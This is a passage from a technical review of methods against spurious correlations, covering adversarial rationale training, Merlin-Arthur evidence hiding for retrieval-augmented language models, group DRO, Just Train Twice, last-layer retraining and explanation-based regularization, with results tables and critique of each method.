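Liu and colleagues compared the selected words with words that people had marked as evidence, because accuracy doesn't measure whether the selected words are the right ones. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of selected words that were marked with the share of marked words that were selected. A perfect match scores 100. The table gives the score without and with the attacker, for generators that select roughly 10%, 20% or 30% of the text.

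| Reviews and aspect | About 10% selected | About 20% selected | About 30% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 → 57.8 | 72.1 → 76.2 | 65.7 → 73.3 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 → 66.6 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 52.0 → 57.0 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 → 62.0 | 58.8 → 59.7 | 41.5 → 43.7 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 → 51.7 | not run | not run |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 → 47.1 | not run | not run |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 → 36.4 | not run | not run |

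The hotel-service result shows that accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model uses the right evidence. The ordinary model classified 97.5% of the reviews correctly and the model trained with the attacker 97.0%, but the second model's evidence matched the annotators' far better.

The average gain over the twelve settings was 5.2 points. Liu and colleagues also added the attacker to FR, an existing method in which the generator and predictor share part of their network to discourage private codes. With FR, the average gain was 2.5 points, and the gain on hotel location was only 0.2. The attacker evidently addresses some of the same problems as earlier defences.

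All the text experiments used a single random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Liu and colleagues argue that improvements across twelve settings are enough to rule out luck. Scores were higher with the attacker in all 24 comparisons across the two sets, which makes the direction of the effect fairly convincing, but the size of any one gain is much less certain. On graph data, where they averaged five seeds, the F1 score on one dataset rose from 36.4 to 40.0, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.5. The hotel scores without the attacker came from an earlier paper. The annotated beer reviews are also mostly favourable (923 of the 936 for appearance), so the scores are a very weak test of how well a model finds evidence for an unfavourable rating.

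The attack success rate, which is how often the attacker's words make the predictor assign a review the opposite of its label, bears more directly on exposure. Liu and colleagues first trained an attacker alongside a predictor that received no instruction, and the attacker succeeded at a high rate on all three beer datasets. With the instruction, the rate fell to about 50%. A two-class predictor that cannot abstain will be wrong half the time if it guesses at random, so 50% suggests that the predictor no longer associates the attacker's words with either class. This is good evidence that an adversary can find words a predictor wrongly relies on, and that training on them reduces that reliance.

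The rate doesn't show which words the attacker found. Some of the attacker's successes may have come from real opinions about another aspect of the beer. When a reviewer loves how a beer looks but dislikes its taste, the attacker can select the complaint about taste. Liu and colleagues consider this useful, because the predictor learns to treat remarks about taste as neutral when it judges appearance.

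If so, the attacker might also weaken a correlation that comes from the dataset. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, describe one in beer reviews. A reputable brand is likely to make a beer that both tastes and looks good, so praise for the taste predicts the appearance rating without being a reason for it. Their method uses no attacker and selects the words whose removal most changes the predicted label. Removing the remarks about taste should change the prediction little while the remarks about appearance remain, so the method treats taste as noise. On six datasets, it improved the overlap with human annotations by up to 10.4% over recent alternatives.

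The attacker was not tested on that correlation because Liu and colleagues ran their 2025 experiments on a version of the beer data from which Lei and colleagues had already removed the built-in spurious correlations. That was the right choice for isolating what the generator adds, but it doesn't show what the attacker would do with the raw reviews.

### Hiding the deciding sentence

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's input. The model's answer may still come from what it memorized in training, or from a passage that only looks relevant. *Bounding Hallucinations*, a later blog post by Parcalabescu, one of the paper's authors, illustrates this with a supply contract. A buyer discovered a defect 15 working days ago and has just notified the supplier by signed letter. One clause requires notice within ten working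 days, and another requires it in writing. If the retrieval program misses the deadline clause, a careless model sees that the letter meets the writing requirement and answers that the notice is in time.

Deiseroth and colleagues create such cases on purpose. Arthur is the language model, which can answer or reply "Reject". Merlin hides parts of the document that Arthur doesn't need, and Morgana hides the parts whose absence is most likely to produce a wrong answer, such as the deadline in the contract.

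Both suppliers choose what to hide using AtMan, which measures how much each part of a text influences a language model's output. A language model draws on earlier text through attention, which gives every word a weight. AtMan sets the weights of one sentence to zero, so the sentence stays in place but no longer affects the answer. For a document of 40 sentences, the training program runs Arthur 40 times, hiding a different sentence each time. After each run, it records the probability of the correct answer and of "Reject". The remaining probability is that of a wrong answer.

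In the January 2026 revision of the paper, Merlin then hides the sentences whose removal left the correct answer most probable, and Morgana hides those whose removal made a wrong answer most probable. Both scores come from the same set of runs. Parcalabescu describes a simpler version that ranks the sentences once by influence, with Merlin hiding the least influential and Morgana the most. Either version needs 40 runs instead of a search through more than a trillion possible selections. The drawback is that if two sentences both state the deadline, hiding either one alone changes little, so both look unimportant.

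In the main experiments, each supplier hides 60% of the document, so Arthur can't recognize Morgana by the amount of missing text. Neither supplier has trainable weights of its own. The program recomputes their choices from the current version of Arthur at every step, so the attack changes as Arthur improves.

Arthur's loss has one part for each version of the document. With $q$ as the question, $c$ as the original document, $c_M$ and $c_{\widehat{M}}$ as Merlin's and Morgana's versions, and $a$ as the correct answer, it is

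$$L = \tfrac14 H_c\big(a, A(q,c)\big) + \tfrac12 H_c\big(a, A(q,c_M)\big) + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12\Big[H_c\big(a, A(q,c_{\widehat{M}})\big)+H_c\big(\text{Reject}, A(q,c_{\widehat{M}})\big)\Big] .$$

The last part of the formula accepts both the correct answer and "Reject", because Morgana sometimes fails to hide all the evidence. Rewarding only rejection could teach Arthur to refuse whenever part of a document is missing. But this part is lowest when Arthur divides his probability equally between the two, even if no evidence is left, so it gives him some reward for answering from memory. Morgana's loss in the image game of Wäldchen and colleagues doesn't do this, since it counts only the sum of the two probabilities.

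### The explained information fraction

Deiseroth and colleagues want a single number for how much of an answer provably came from the document. They score every answer as right or wrong, so even an open-ended task has only two outcomes and at most one bit of information. The theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues uses completeness and soundness to bound the error rate, and the entropy of that error rate is the remaining uncertainty. For example, an error rate of 5% leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so 0.71 bits are certified.

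The *explained information fraction* divides the certified bits by all the information that the model's answers carry about the correct ones, whatever its source. Measured over every question, the fraction can be misleadingly high for a bad model, because frequent wrong answers shrink the divisor. Deiseroth and colleagues therefore also report a conditional version, restricted to questions that the model answers correctly from the full document, which makes the divisor exactly one bit.

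The number depends on the paper's untested assumptions that the asymmetric feature correlation $\kappa$ and the relative success rate $\alpha$ are both about 1. The paper argues that heavily biased data would be rare in this setting, but these are strong assumptions for a question about shortcuts that come from the dataset.

### Results by model and dataset

Deiseroth and colleagues trained three small open models, two from Meta's Llama 3.2 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. SQuAD2.0 has questions about single passages, some of them unanswerable. HotpotQA's questions are all answerable and require combining facts from different passages. TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions with noisy retrieved documents. Each cell of the table gives the figure before training, after standard fine-tuning, and after Merlin-Arthur training. Accuracy is measured with the original documents, and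 the other columns cover only the questions the model answered correctly with those documents.

| Model | Dataset | Soundness (%) | Completeness (%) | Accuracy (%) | Explained information fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | SQuAD2.0 | 89 / 84 / 96 | 98 / 99 / 99 | 31 / 74 / 72 | 0 / 0.34 / 0.62 |
| Llama 1B | HotpotQA | 35 / 26 / 90 | 93 / 98 / 90 | 51 / 80 / 83 | 0 / 0 / 0.31 |
| Llama 1B | TriviaQA | 95 / 91 / 91 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 27 / 59 / 57 | 0 / 0.03 / 0.29 |
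| Llama 3B | SQuAD2.0 | 83 / 78 / 97 | 98 / 99 / 97 | 48 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 0.39 / 0.59 |
| Llama 3B | HotpotQA | 51 / 28 / 92 | 94 / 99 / 94 | 61 / 84 / 86 | 0 / 0 / 0.35 |
| Llama 3B | TriviaQA | 62 / 95 / 93 | 98 / 98 / 100 | 43 / 60 / 63 | 0 / 0.25 / 0.61 |
| Qwen 4B | SQuAD2.0 | 92 / 84 / 98 | 97 / 99 / 95 | 46 / 81 / 80 | 0 / 0.45 / 0.58 |
| Qwen 4B | HotpotQA | 39 / 24 / 92 | 94 / 99 / 93 | 44 / 84 / 86 | 0 / 0 / 0.37 |
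| Qwen 4B | TriviaQA | 91 / 92 / 85 | 98 / 98 / 100 | 37 / 62 / 62 | 0 / 0.17 / 0.55 |

The effect is largest on HotpotQA. Standard fine-tuning lowered soundness to between 24% and 28%, even though every model was prompted to reject unsupported questions. The data contained no unanswerable questions, so training never rewarded rejection. Morgana's versions supplied the missing examples, and soundness rose to between 90% and 92% with no loss of accuracy. Completeness was five to eight points lower than with standard fine-tuning, so the models had become somewhat more likely to reject questions.

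On TriviaQA, soundness fell after Merlin-Arthur training from 95% to 91% for the smallest model and from 91% to 85% for Qwen. The smallest model's drop may not be a real decline, because the share of questions it answered correctly rose from 27% to 57%, so the two soundness figures cover different sets of questions. Standard fine-tuning is a fairer comparison because it led to about the same accuracy. Compared with standard fine-tuning, Merlin-Arthur training did not improve TriviaQA soundness for any of the three models, and Qwen's soundness was seven points lower.

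The fractions in the last column are hard to reconcile with the other columns. On HotpotQA, the smallest model has 90% completeness and soundness, for which the theorem guarantees about 0.28 bits, close to the reported 0.31. On TriviaQA, the same model has 99% completeness and 91% soundness after either kind of training, yet the fraction is 0.03 in one case and 0.29 in the other. Something other than these two averages must affect it. The soundness figures are easier to interpret, but they support a narrower conclusion than the fractions do.

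Deiseroth and colleagues also found that Merlin's version of a document contained the evidence supporting the answer less often after standard fine-tuning than after Merlin-Arthur training. The models with standard fine-tuning still answered almost every question correctly, and the researchers attribute this accuracy to spurious cues. They also found signs that the models had relied on memory. Before training, the probability of the correct answer rose again when Morgana hid nearly the whole document, but this no longer happened after Merlin-Arthur training.

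These observations expose a lack of dependence on the evidence, but they don't identify a cue. To test whether the method can identify one, someone would have to add a cue to the training documents, such as a stock phrase that accompanies one kind of answer, and then check whether AtMan picks it out and whether the trained model ignores it once the link between phrase and answer is broken. Deiseroth and colleagues also used the hidden versions to train the program that finds documents. With Merlin's versions as good matches and Morgana's as near misses, it ranked the right document higher than a program trained in the usual way did. They had first weakened the program by resetting two of its twelve layers, because it was otherwise almost perfect on these datasets.

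### Larger models and a legal file

In the post, Parcalabescu reports results for a fourth model, with 32 billion parameters, and two further benchmarks. Wrong answers on documents with insufficient evidence fell by 18 to 20 percentage points compared with standard training. These results aren't directly comparable with the table, because Parcalabescu counts only abstention as sound, while in the paper a correct answer also counts. The stricter rule makes sense, since a model that answers correctly without the evidence is probably answering from memory. Parcalabescu also argues that hiding parts of an input can separate cows from grass even if they always occur together, and that a weak Morgana can only make the score too low. The benchmark results don't test either claim.

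In August 2026, the German AI company Aleph Alpha tried the method on the planning file for a hydrogen pipeline. Each of the 100 questions was whether the project met a legal condition, and the file didn't settle 22 of them. An internal model with 30 billion parameters, trained with Merlin and Morgana on very different data, identified 20 of those 22 as unsettled. Without that training, the same model identified 11. Of four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, three identified 16 each and one identified 6.

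The trained model gave five wrong verdicts and Claude Opus 4.8 gave 15, yet Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate system overall. The trained model must therefore have declined to give a verdict on at least ten items that the file did settle. Every system answered each item only once, and all the items came from a single project, so the comparison between the two versions of the internal model is suggestive at best.

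One question was whether the project qualified for an exemption from nature-protection rules. The file mentioned an overriding public interest in hydrogen pipelines, but in support of a different request. The model with standard training treated this passage as sufficient grounds for the exemption, while the answer from the model trained with Merlin and Morgana was that the file didn't settle the question. The passage is a plausible example of a misleading cue in a real document. But nobody has shown that such passages were correlated with positive verdicts in the training data, and the model with standard training could have made the same mistake by misreading the file.

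## The case for group robustness methods

Searching for misleading evidence makes sense when nobody knows what a model relies on, but often somebody knows or could guess. Anyone who looked through the cow and camel photos would soon notice the grass. Supporters of group robustness methods start from such knowledge. If people can name the rare groups, training can protect those groups directly, and nobody has to inspect any evidence. It doesn't matter which features the model uses, as long as it also classifies cows on sand correctly.

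Sagawa and colleagues argue that groups chosen in advance can describe many of the shifts that researchers have found in practice, including artifacts in medical images and differences between patient populations. They also warn against preparing a model for every conceivable change in the data, because guarding against implausible changes may reduce its accuracy.

### A game over groups

Ordinary training assumes that the groups will keep the shares $p_g$ that they have in the training data. Suppose instead that an opponent may choose any shares $q_g$ that add up to 1. If $R_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ of a model with weights $\theta$, the model now has to minimize the largest loss that the opponent can cause:

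$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta) .$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the worst group. This is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO.

Jumping to the worst group at every step makes training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues let the opponent shift weight gradually:

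$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta R_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta R_h}} ,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The model then takes a gradient step on the reweighted loss, and the two moves alternate. Sagawa and colleagues prove that this procedure converges when the loss is convex, which it isn't for neural networks. It adds less than 5% to the running time.

Suppose that, in one round on the cow and camel photos, a model uses only the background and gives 90% probability to the animal the background suggests. Its loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$ when the background is right and $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.303$ when it is wrong. The opponent starts with equal weights and takes a large step of $\eta = 1$ to keep the numbers simple.

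| Group | Share of the photos | Loss | Old weight | Factor $e^{\eta R_g}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 49.5% | 0.105 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.05 |
| Cows on sand | 0.5% | 2.303 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Camels on sand | 49.5% | 0.105 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.05 |
| Camels on grass | 0.5% | 2.303 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.45 |

Suppose the model then relies slightly more on the background, meaning that the log-odds of the background's answer go up. The loss changes at a rate of $-0.1$ on photos where the background is right and $+0.9$ where it is wrong. In ordinary training the overall rate is $0.99 \cdot (-0.1) + 0.01 \cdot 0.9 = -0.09$. More reliance lowers the loss, so the model learns to rely on the background more. With the opponent's weights the rate is $0.1 \cdot (-0.1) + 0.9 \cdot 0.9 = +0.80$, so the model learns to rely on it less. The background has no influence left once the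 answer it suggests has a probability of 50%. All four groups then have the same loss, and the model can improve further only by using the animal's shape.

The adversarial evidence supplier did much worse on this problem. Against Morgana, Arthur still gave "cow" a probability of 97% when shown grass. Both opponents depend on the same 20 exceptional photos, but Morgana's successes count only once per photo. The group opponent can give those photos 90% of the total weight because someone has labelled them.

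### Why the network must not memorize the exceptions

The group opponent works by reweighting losses, so it has almost no effect when every group's loss is close to zero. A large network can reach that point by memorizing the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues observed this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where the label is blond or dark hair and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training faces are blond men. With the usual settings, group DRO classified every training face correctly but had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in the test set, the same as ordinary training.

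The remedy was strong regularization, which limits how closely the network can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues made the usual penalty on large weights 1,000 times stronger on CelebA and 10,000 times stronger on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy under group DRO rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 37.8% and 21.3% under ordinary training with the same penalties. A network this restricted gets some training examples wrong, and under ordinary training those errors are concentrated in the rare groups. Stopping training after one pass through the data had a similar effect.

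Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. For the regularized Waterbirds model, the drop was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. For the cows and camels, this term would be about ten times larger for a group of 10 photos than for one of 990. Adding it on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

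Fixed group weights achieve most of the worst-group accuracy that group DRO achieves with an opponent. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled all groups equally often, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. The opponent has the advantage of responding to how hard a group is as well as how rare it is.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

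Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which is often expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) replaces these labels with the mistakes of an ordinary model. It trains this first model only briefly, before the model can memorize the exceptions to the spurious pattern, and then trains a second model on data in which each example the first misclassified appears $\lambda$ times.

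If the first model followed the background rule exactly, it would misclassify only the 10 cows on sand and the 10 camels on grass. With $\lambda = 99$, each of these groups would count as 990 photos, which would balance the four groups without anyone having labelled them.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the smallest group, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. Waterbirds on water were also overrepresented, although their background fits the label, probably because waterbirds are rare in the data overall. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the original error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters far more than the particular photos.

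The method still needs some group labels to choose when to stop the first model and how large to make $\lambda$. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose the values that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The labelled set can be small, though. On Waterbirds, 119 validation photos worked as well as all 1,199, but with about 60, worst-group accuracy was 76.0%.

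### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that networks rely on spurious features mostly because of how this layer weights them. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. It scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 93.7% when they replaced every background with plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the first network could recognize the birds almost as well but gave the background too much weight in its answers. The networks' pretraining on a large general image collection probably helped, although Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets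 without it.

Their method keeps the earlier layers and replaces the last one with a new layer, fitted on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. They take this set from the validation data, keeping every example of the smallest group and a random selection from the others. Fitting the new layer takes minutes, and the only setting to tune is the regularization strength. The method needs group labels only for the validation data, but it uses them for training as well as tuning.

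More recent methods are designed to work without these labels. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last layer with many small classifiers. Each stores one typical point per class, called a prototype, and assigns an input to the class whose prototype is nearest. A penalty on similar prototypes pushes the classifiers to use different features. One might separate cows from camels by the hump and another by the colour of the coat, so the averaged answer depends less on the grass.

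Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, go back to the first model's mistakes. Their method, MARLA, weights each held-out training example by how much probability the model gives to wrong answers. It then finds the few directions in the network's features along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and corrects the model's answers only along those directions. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.1% with this restriction and 82.0% when the whole last layer could change.

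### Opponents that infer the groups

Group DRO's opponent chooses weights for groups that people have defined. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020), the opponent finds the groups itself. It takes an ordinary model, which stays fixed, and looks for the division of the training data into two parts that makes the model's reliability differ most between them. It measures reliability by how much scaling the model's confidence up or down would change the loss in each part.

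If the model follows the background rule, the best division puts all photos where background and animal match in one part and the mismatches in the other. The model would then do better by being more confident on the matches and giving the opposite answer on the mismatches. Creager and colleagues then train a new model to do well in both parts, using group DRO or a similar method.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, about three quarters of the gain from using the true groups, which raised it to 84.6% in the same study. On handwritten digits with a misleading colour, the inferred groups worked slightly better than the dataset's own groups. But the opponent can only find a feature that the first model relies on. When Creager and colleagues changed the digit data so that shape predicted the label better than colour did, the first model learned shape. The opponent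 then divided the data by the wrong feature, and the final model did worse than ordinary training.

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train both players at once. The opponent is a second model that sees an example $x_i$ and its label $y_i$ and returns a number $f(x_i, y_i)$ between 0 and 1. The example's weight among $n$ examples is

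$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j,y_j)} .$$

The opponent is trained to raise the same weighted loss that the classifier is trained to lower. Since the opponent has to give similar weights to similar examples, it has to find a region of the data where errors are common and can't just pick out isolated errors, many of which may come from wrong labels.

How well this works depends on the opponent's capacity. Lahoti and colleagues got their best results with a linear opponent. In the cows and camels example, a linear opponent given the background and the label could single out the cows on sand or the camels on grass, but not both, because no weighted sum of background and label is high for exactly those two combinations. A more flexible opponent could single out both, but with a greater risk of focusing on mislabeled examples.

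Lahoti and colleagues used three tables of personal data rather than Waterbirds or CelebA, and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The worst-off group's AUC rose from 0.867 to 0.881 on census data and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law school records, but fell from 0.674 to 0.658 on criminal records. A simple model could predict a person's race from the other columns and the label with at least 90% accuracy in the first two tables, but only 61% in the criminal records. The opponent therefore had little information for identifying groups there, and the labels are unreliable enough to mislead it.

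### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets in *Change is Hard*, training over 10,000 models. Their hardest setting provides no group labels, so methods that need groups treat each class as a group. They chose each method's settings by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. The table combines their results in the no-label setting with the best figures from the other studies.

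| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | none | 69.1 | 57.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| Group DRO over classes | none | none | 73.1 | 68.3 | Yang and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | none | none | 71.2 | 48.3 | Yang and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced by class | none | none | 89.0 | 73.7 | Yang and colleagues |
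| Diverse prototypes | none | none | 91.0 | 81.9 | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| MARLA | none | none | 90.1 | 82.8 | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| Environment inference with group DRO | none | settings partly reused from earlier work | 78.7 | not tested | Creager and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | none | tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues |
| MARLA | none | tuning | 90.7 | 85.0 | Gourabathina and colleagues |
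| Group inference via data comparison | none | tuning | 86.3 | 89.4 | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced by group | none | tuning and training the last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Group DRO | every example | tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | Sagawa and colleagues |

Differences of a few points between studies mean little because each study used its own implementation, but the larger pattern is clear enough. Methods that infer groups can match group DRO on CelebA when they use group labels only for tuning. Without any group labels, the newest methods match group DRO on Waterbirds but trail it by about six points on CelebA.

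The Waterbirds result is less impressive than it looks because the prototype method fits its classifiers on validation data. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds validation set so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, whereas a typical validation set would share the skew of the training data. The method therefore learns from photos in which the background doesn't predict the kind of bird. It uses no group labels, but someone had to know about the background to produce this balanced data. MARLA fits its correction on a slice of the skewed training set, so its 90.1% is stronger evidence, although its settings were tuned on the balanced validation photos.

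Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues found this method surprisingly effective. Across six datasets, its worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when choosing by overall accuracy. But in a random slice of the cow and camel photos, the background rule is right on 99% of each class and the imperfect shape rule on only 97%, so worst-class accuracy would favour the background rule. It probably helps on CelebA because only 15% of the training faces are blond, so a model that does poorly on the rare group also tends to do poorly on a whole class.

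Across 12 datasets, average worst-group accuracy without group labels was 59.9% for ordinary training, 60.1% for Just Train Twice, 64.5% for group DRO over classes and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. The methods helped with spurious correlations and with rare classes. They did little when a feature was rare without being tied to a class, and nothing when the test data contained kinds of examples missing from training. Yang and colleagues also found that, on datasets with spurious correlations, balancing the data for the last layer alone raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing it for the earlier layers lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' view that ordinary training learns the right features but weights them badly.

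Worst-group accuracy can also improve while predictions of some class become less reliable. On several datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, which is the share of correct predictions for the class where that share is lowest. For example, a model can identify more blond men correctly by labeling more people blond, including more with dark hair. In medical diagnosis, such a model would raise more false alarms.

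### When nobody can name the shortcut

The obvious objection is that no one has labels for an unknown shortcut. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues concede that this applies even to their own method, since whoever labels the validation set has to know which spurious correlation to look for.

However, group DRO can work with only a rough guess at the spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without using gender labels in training. They instead used a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Combined with hair colour, these attributes made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the true groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

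Gourabathina and colleagues tested incomplete knowledge in a different way, using online comments in which mentions of certain identities correlate with the label "toxic". They defined the training groups by a single identity, then measured performance on the worst group across all identities. Group DRO reached between 62.9% and 66.7%, depending on which identity defined the groups, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training. Protecting one group evidently helped others here, perhaps because the model relied on all such mentions in a similar way.

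Group DRO isn't guaranteed to protect a group that nobody listed. Ordinary training already minimizes the average loss, so lowering the loss for one group has to raise it for another, and group DRO ignores the increase if it falls on an unlisted group. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of groups contains at least one whose omission has a bad result. Either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or group DRO has a solution that does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. The proof doesn't identify that group or show that omitting any other group does harm.

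Inferring the groups removes the need to list them but requires assumptions, because no method can recover the groups from the data alone. The methods above assume that a first model relies on the shortcut and that its mistakes are concentrated where the shortcut fails. Wrong labels break the second assumption, because a mislabelled cow on grass looks just like an exception to the shortcut. Lahoti and colleagues found that their method got worse as they added wrong labels, and Gourabathina and colleagues list the same weakness for MARLA.

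Inferred groups could also expose a shortcut, if someone looks at them. On Waterbirds, the opponent in Creager and colleagues' method put most of the mismatched photos in one group, and a person who saw waterbirds in forests next to landbirds at sea might well suspect the background. Creager and colleagues suggest this use but leave it to future work. The error set of Just Train Twice would be harder to interpret. Judging by the group sizes and rates that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues report, a little over half of it is waterbirds on water, so someone browsing it could easily conclude that the model just has trouble with waterbirds.

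## The case for regularizing explanations

Group DRO and Morgana both depend on the 20 cow and camel photos that contradict the background rule. A person needs no such photos to know that standing on grass doesn't make an animal a cow. Explanation-based regularization uses this knowledge in training by penalizing the model for responding to parts of the input that the person has marked as irrelevant. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) presents this as an advantage in fields such as medical imaging, where the data may not include enough examples that break the correlation.

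### Penalizing the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the *input gradient* as the explanation. It measures how much the model's output would change if one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, changed slightly. A person supplies a mask $A$, in which $A_{nd}=1$ means that value $d$ of example $n$ should be irrelevant. With $\hat y_{nk}$ as the probability that the model gives class $k$ on example $n$, and $c(n)$ as the correct class, the loss is

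$$L = -\sum_n \log \hat y_{n,c(n)} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The $\lambda_1$ term is new. It grows when the model is sensitive to a marked value, and it is zero for examples that nobody has marked. The other terms are the usual loss and the usual penalty on large weights $\theta_i$.

A two-feature version of the cow problem shows what the new part does. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ for a cow's shape and $-1$ for a camel's, and $x_2$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. Every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, so the two features always agree. The model turns the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ into a probability $p$ of "cow" with the function $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. On these data the score depends only on $w_1+w_2$. If someone marks the background as irrelevant, the penalty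 on each photo is $\big((1-2p)\,w_2\big)^2$.

| Weight on shape | Weight on background | Training loss per photo | Explanation penalty | Probability of "cow" for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.018 | 8.36 | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 3.72 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 98% |

The three models fit the training data equally well. The usual weight penalty would favour the equal split, which has the smallest sum of squares, and leave the label for a cow on sand to chance. Only the explanation penalty favours the model that ignores the background.

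The penalty is also zero when $p$ is 50%, so a model can avoid it by predicting 50% for every photo. Ross and colleagues found that accuracy fell to chance when $\lambda_1$ was too large. They recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about the same size, rather than choosing it by accuracy on validation photos, which usually contain the same shortcut.

Their cleanest test used tiny images of 5 by 5 pixels. In one class, the four corners were always the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were always different colours. Images in the other class met neither condition. Without masks, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the masks marked the corners, it learned the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. Both rules fitted every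 image, so the masks alone must have caused the change.

Ross and colleagues also built Decoy MNIST, which adds a grey square to one corner of each image. The square's shade reveals the digit during training but is random in the test. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same network on unaltered digits. With the squares marked as irrelevant, the network matched its score on unaltered digits.

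### Coloured patches in skin images

Penalizing gradients is expensive because training then has to compute the gradient of a gradient. A gradient also describes pixels one at a time, while networks respond to combinations of pixels. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are useful*, therefore penalize a different explanation, called contextual decomposition. It follows a chosen group of pixels $S$ through the network and splits the output of every layer into the part that comes from the group and everything else. At the last layer, the group's part, $\beta(x_S)$, is its importance score. The loss becomes

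$$L = -\sum_i \log \hat y_{i,c(i)} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \big\rVert_1 ,$$

where $e_{i,S}$ is the importance that a person thinks the group should have.

They applied this to 21,654 photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the benign images show a coloured patch next to the lesion and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn that a patch means "benign". A program made the masks, so nobody had to draw them by hand. It divided each image into regions and picked out those whose colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. Training then pushed the importance of these regions towards zero.

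The table gives results on test images without patches. F1 and AUC here both measure how well the network picks out malignant lesions.

| Training | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, leaving out the images with patches | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.75 |
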